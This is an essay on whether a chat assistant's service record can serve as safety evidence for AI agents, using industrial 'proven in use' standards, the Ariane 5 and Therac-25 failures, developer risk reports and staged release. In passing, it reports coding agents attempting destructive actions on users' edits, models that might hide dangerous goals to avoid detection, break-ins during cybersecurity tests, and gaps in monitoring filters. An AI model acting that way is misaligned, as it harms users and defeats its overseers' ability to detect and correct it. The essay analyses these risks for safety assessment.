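Engineers in other industries have long had to decide whether a component that worked well in one system can go into another. Safety standards for industrial plants, cars and aircraft let a record of past use replace some of the usual evidence of safe design, but only under strict conditions. A chat assistant's record would not meet most of those conditions if a developer offered it as evidence for an agent.

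### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. A component counts as "proven in use" under this standard if operating experience shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls this kind of evidence product service history.

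The service record has to come from the same version that engineers plan to use. IEC 61508 limits the record to one specific configuration of the component. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry group, lists records of firmware revisions among the minimum evidence. Under DO-178C, uncontrolled code changes during the service period can invalidate the whole record.

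The old and new operating conditions must also be comparable. *Prior use*, a definition from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, calls for data from "very similar applications". Under IEC 61508, the conditions of use include anything that could trigger a hidden fault, such as the component's functions, the systems it connects to and how people operate it. If the old and new conditions differ in any way, the claim also needs analysis and testing, according to the industrial controls company Omron.

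Failure reporting must be nearly complete, because an unrecorded failure looks the same as a success. The 61508 Association expects a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, and regular reviews of the data. An applicant under DO-178C must show that people reported problems during the service period and that the reports are still retrievable.

The last requirement is enough hours of service. If a component has run for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, and the developer wants to show with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour, then

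$$T=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, as in the earlier calculation for a count of zero. The second-highest of IEC 61508's four safety levels allows less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of continuous operation, so a component would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the hours needed for the same failure rate to 12 million, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains.

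These are large numbers even for old and reliable equipment. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes reviewing a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. In 50 years, one installation runs for about 438,000 hours. Reaching 30 million hours would take nearly 70 such installations, all running the same version and keeping a complete log of failures.

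Even a record that meets every condition replaces only part of the safety case. Omron points out that it can't replace the requirements on hardware architecture, random hardware failures or the system's response to detected faults.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4, in the system that measures the rocket's position and motion. One function aligned that system before launch. It kept running for a while after lift-off, which had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5.

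The alignment function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven conversions that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

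Ariane 4's service record did not cover the velocities that caused the overflow, so another hundred successful flights would not have revealed the problem, but a ground test would have. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software in a simulation with the flight's real trajectory. Nobody had done so earlier, partly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

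### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how its manufacturer, AECL, reused software from earlier machines. One of those machines, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. AECL left out much of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

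In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software registered only part of the change. The machine then delivered a beam about 100 times as strong as intended. After the accidents became known, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. When his students typed in unusual sequences, the machine blew fuses. The fault had seemed like only a nuisance because the hardware had caught every error.

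The Therac-20 had a high rate of dangerous errors and a catch rate near 100%. When AECL removed the hardware checks, the catch rate fell and patients received overdoses. This broke the condition that checks in the new use must be as effective as those in the old one. On the Therac-20, the danger would have shown up in a count of blown fuses but not in a count of overdoses.

AECL's reporting was poor as well. Its 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining software errors on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. After the first Tyler accident, the company told the hospital it knew of no earlier overexposures, although it had investigated one in Ontario the year before.

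### A chat record against the same requirements

Hours of service are the easiest requirement for a chat assistant to meet. If ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users each spent ten minutes a week with it, they would accumulate 30 million hours in about a day and a half. But none of those hours would count as evidence about a harm that an AI can cause only with tools.

The version requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's model every few months and sometimes changes its standing instructions in between. The standards would require a separate analysis of each change before the old record could count. Turning a chat assistant into an agent changes the configuration even if the model's weights stay the same, because the developer adds tools, new instructions and the software that runs them.

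A model's record as a chat assistant also fails the requirement that past and new conditions of use be comparable. The functions performed, the connections to other systems and the human factors, all of which IEC 61508 gives as examples of such conditions, change when a model becomes an agent. The standard also requires a component accepted on its service record to have a restricted and clearly specified function, which a general-purpose model lacks both as a chat assistant and as an agent.

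Users report only some of the failures in chat, because many never find out that an answer was wrong or never connect it with what happened later. The developer's own logs can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the bioweapon filters and the logging of flagged messages on platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through those platforms.

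Anyone who counted flagged messages on those platforms would have found none. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could correct the record by having a model search everything users had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer might not be able to correct an agent's record this way, because the transcript may not show what happened to a file or a customer afterwards.

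The standards also put the burden of proof on the end user. The 61508 Association stresses that the end user keeps overall responsibility for the safety system, even after paying a supplier to assess it. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't inspect the developer's conversations, so it can't check whether the record applies to its own use.

These standards are for systems whose failure can kill people, so applying them in full to an agent that sorts email would be excessive. A developer could reasonably accept fewer hours of service or less confidence when the possible damage is small. But lowering those requirements wouldn't fix a mismatch between the conditions of past service and those of the new use, the kind of mismatch that destroyed Ariane 5.

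### OpenAI's conversational tests for a coding agent

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the coding agent generally handled requests for prohibited content in conversation as well as GPT-5.1 or better. But OpenAI doesn't believe these tests are "reflective of real-world risk" for the model, which it did not intend to offer for general chat. It published the results for consistency with earlier releases.

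OpenAI relied on other evidence for the risks specific to the agent. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. So it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built a new test to measure the result. OpenAI could hardly have found this problem in a chat record, because it arises only when a person and a model are changing the same files.

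OpenAI gave the chat test scores almost no weight, but it used its chat training as a starting point for the agent. It expected its existing training against harmful requests to produce refusals on related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. For malware, it wrote a more detailed policy and created additional training data.

### Anthropic's use of past deployments

Anthropic makes more use of its record. Since October 2025 it has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage their developer or other organisations in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The first was a trial run, and its summary, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rates the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR endorsed that rating but questioned some of the evidence behind it.

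Anthropic (2025) bases part of its argument about Claude Opus 4 on experience with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model. The company's past models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, broad use by staff, and ordinary and high-stakes use by customers. Anthropic argues that Opus 4 was similar enough for this to be some evidence about it too. Anthropic had already used Sonnet 3.7 widely for agentic coding on its own research systems, so the old record included the kind of work Opus 4 would do. This makes the argument much stronger than one that used evidence from chat to judge agents.

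Anthropic also listed changes that would call the report into doubt, much like the standards' rules on versions. One was broadly releasing a newly fine-tuned model without repeating at least part of the safety assessment, unless the change was a small patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation. Another was a fivefold increase in the scale of training. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all came out before Anthropic finalised the report, but only Opus 4.1 stayed within these limits.

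The first tests of Opus 4 found that it usually rebutted users' delusions early in a conversation. A larger investigation after release showed that the model became less reliable if the simulated user kept insisting, a weakness the first tests had missed. So even within chat, results from short conversations did not fully apply to long ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, also have sections on experience with earlier models. In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic gave past experience less weight, explaining that Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs. It rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

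The argument also depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to notice a problem. Let $d$ be the chance that a dangerous model would have shown detectable signs by now, and suppose that a safe model never shows any. After a clean record,

$$\text{odds of danger afterwards}=\text{odds before}\times(1-d)$$

If $d$ is 90%, a clean record cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were. If $d$ is 20%, the odds fall by only a fifth, however long the record is. Anthropic believes that models up to Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals across so much use, which implies a high $d$. It acknowledges that a model could in principle stay harmless for months to avoid being caught, but considers this very unlikely for those models.

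### Why the August rating rose

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but that it had raised the rating because of greater uncertainty. According to a review of the draft by an instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, senior staff had disagreed about the decision.

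The incidents seem a good reason to lower the estimate of $d$. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old test runs. The company's monitoring of internal use also has gaps. thezvi says people review roughly 50 agent runs a week, after automated filters narrow the selection. In two of Anthropic's tests, the second filter discarded most of the real problems that the first had caught.

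Thezvi would rate the risk as at least low and perhaps medium. One of his arguments is that the total can't be very low because Anthropic rated one component of it, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as low. This seems right, although the labels have no published numerical definitions, so it is hard to say how much the difference between "very low" and "low" means.

The August report also covered a more capable internal model that Anthropic called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability. Those tests would normally help show whether a new model is close enough to the old ones for their record to apply to it.

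Neither rating covers most of the harms that agents have caused so far. Anthropic excludes "honest mistakes" from this category of risk and counts only actions that contribute to a catastrophe. A model could often delete customers' databases by accident without affecting the rating.

### Staged release

A developer can avoid relying heavily on an old record by collecting a new one under conditions that limit the damage. In a staged release, an agent starts with few permissions and receives more as its record at each level grows. Waymo did something similar when it removed its safety drivers gradually. For an AI agent, the stages could run as follows:

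1. The agent reads files and proposes changes, but can't make them.
2. It edits a copy that the user can restore.
3. It edits live files and sends messages within the company.
4. It contacts outsiders and spends money up to a limit.

Before each stage, the developer decides how many opportunities for harm it must observe and how many failures it will accept. If there are more failures than that, it withdraws the new permission.

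OpenAI used a simple version of this with Codex, launching the cloud version without network access to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered feedback. Later it let users choose which websites the agent could reach for each project. OpenAI said it made the change because users understood the risks and wanted the choice, and it gave no error rate that the first version had to meet. A good record without network access would have been little evidence about attacks through websites.

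Anthropic has limited who can use its strongest models and where. It gave Mythos Preview first to its own staff, then to a small group of customers. thezvi reports that Model 2 went first to parts of the company with better controls.

These early users may not be typical. Anthropic says its staff are more cautious with a new model in the first few days and more inclined to report problems. Failure reports are therefore more complete, but staff also catch a larger share of failures before any harm is done, so the harm rate may increase when people become less cautious.

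The main cost of staged release is time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants the expected loss from wrong payments to stay below one cent per session. If a wrong payment could cost as much as the agent's spending limit, each tenfold increase in the limit requires ten times as many sessions without a wrong payment:

| New spending limit | Clean sessions needed first | Time at 1,000 sessions a day |
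|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| $1,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| $10,000 | 3 million | 8 years |

More users would shorten these times but would also expose more people before the company knew the error rate. If the agent made a wrong payment once in 10,000 sessions, a pilot with 1,000 sessions a day would produce about one every ten days, while a release with a million sessions a day would produce 100 on the first day.

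The company could also replace a model before that model had finished a stage. If it did this every two months and started again each time, it would never collect more than about 60,000 sessions per model or get past the $100 limit. It could count part of the previous model's record, but it would then have to argue that the two models were similar enough, as Anthropic does.

The table is also valid only if wrong payments are no more common at a higher limit. Fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent that can spend $10,000 than one that can spend $100, so a clean record at the lower limit may understate the risk at the higher one. Each increase in permissions is a small distribution shift, so the developer has to watch the first sessions at each new level closely.

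Staged release works worst for harms that are rare and severe. A small pilot will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million sessions, but a full release with a million sessions a day would produce one about every ten days. For these harms the developer has to rely on limits that hold even when the agent makes a mistake, such as backups the agent can't delete or a spending cap the bank enforces.
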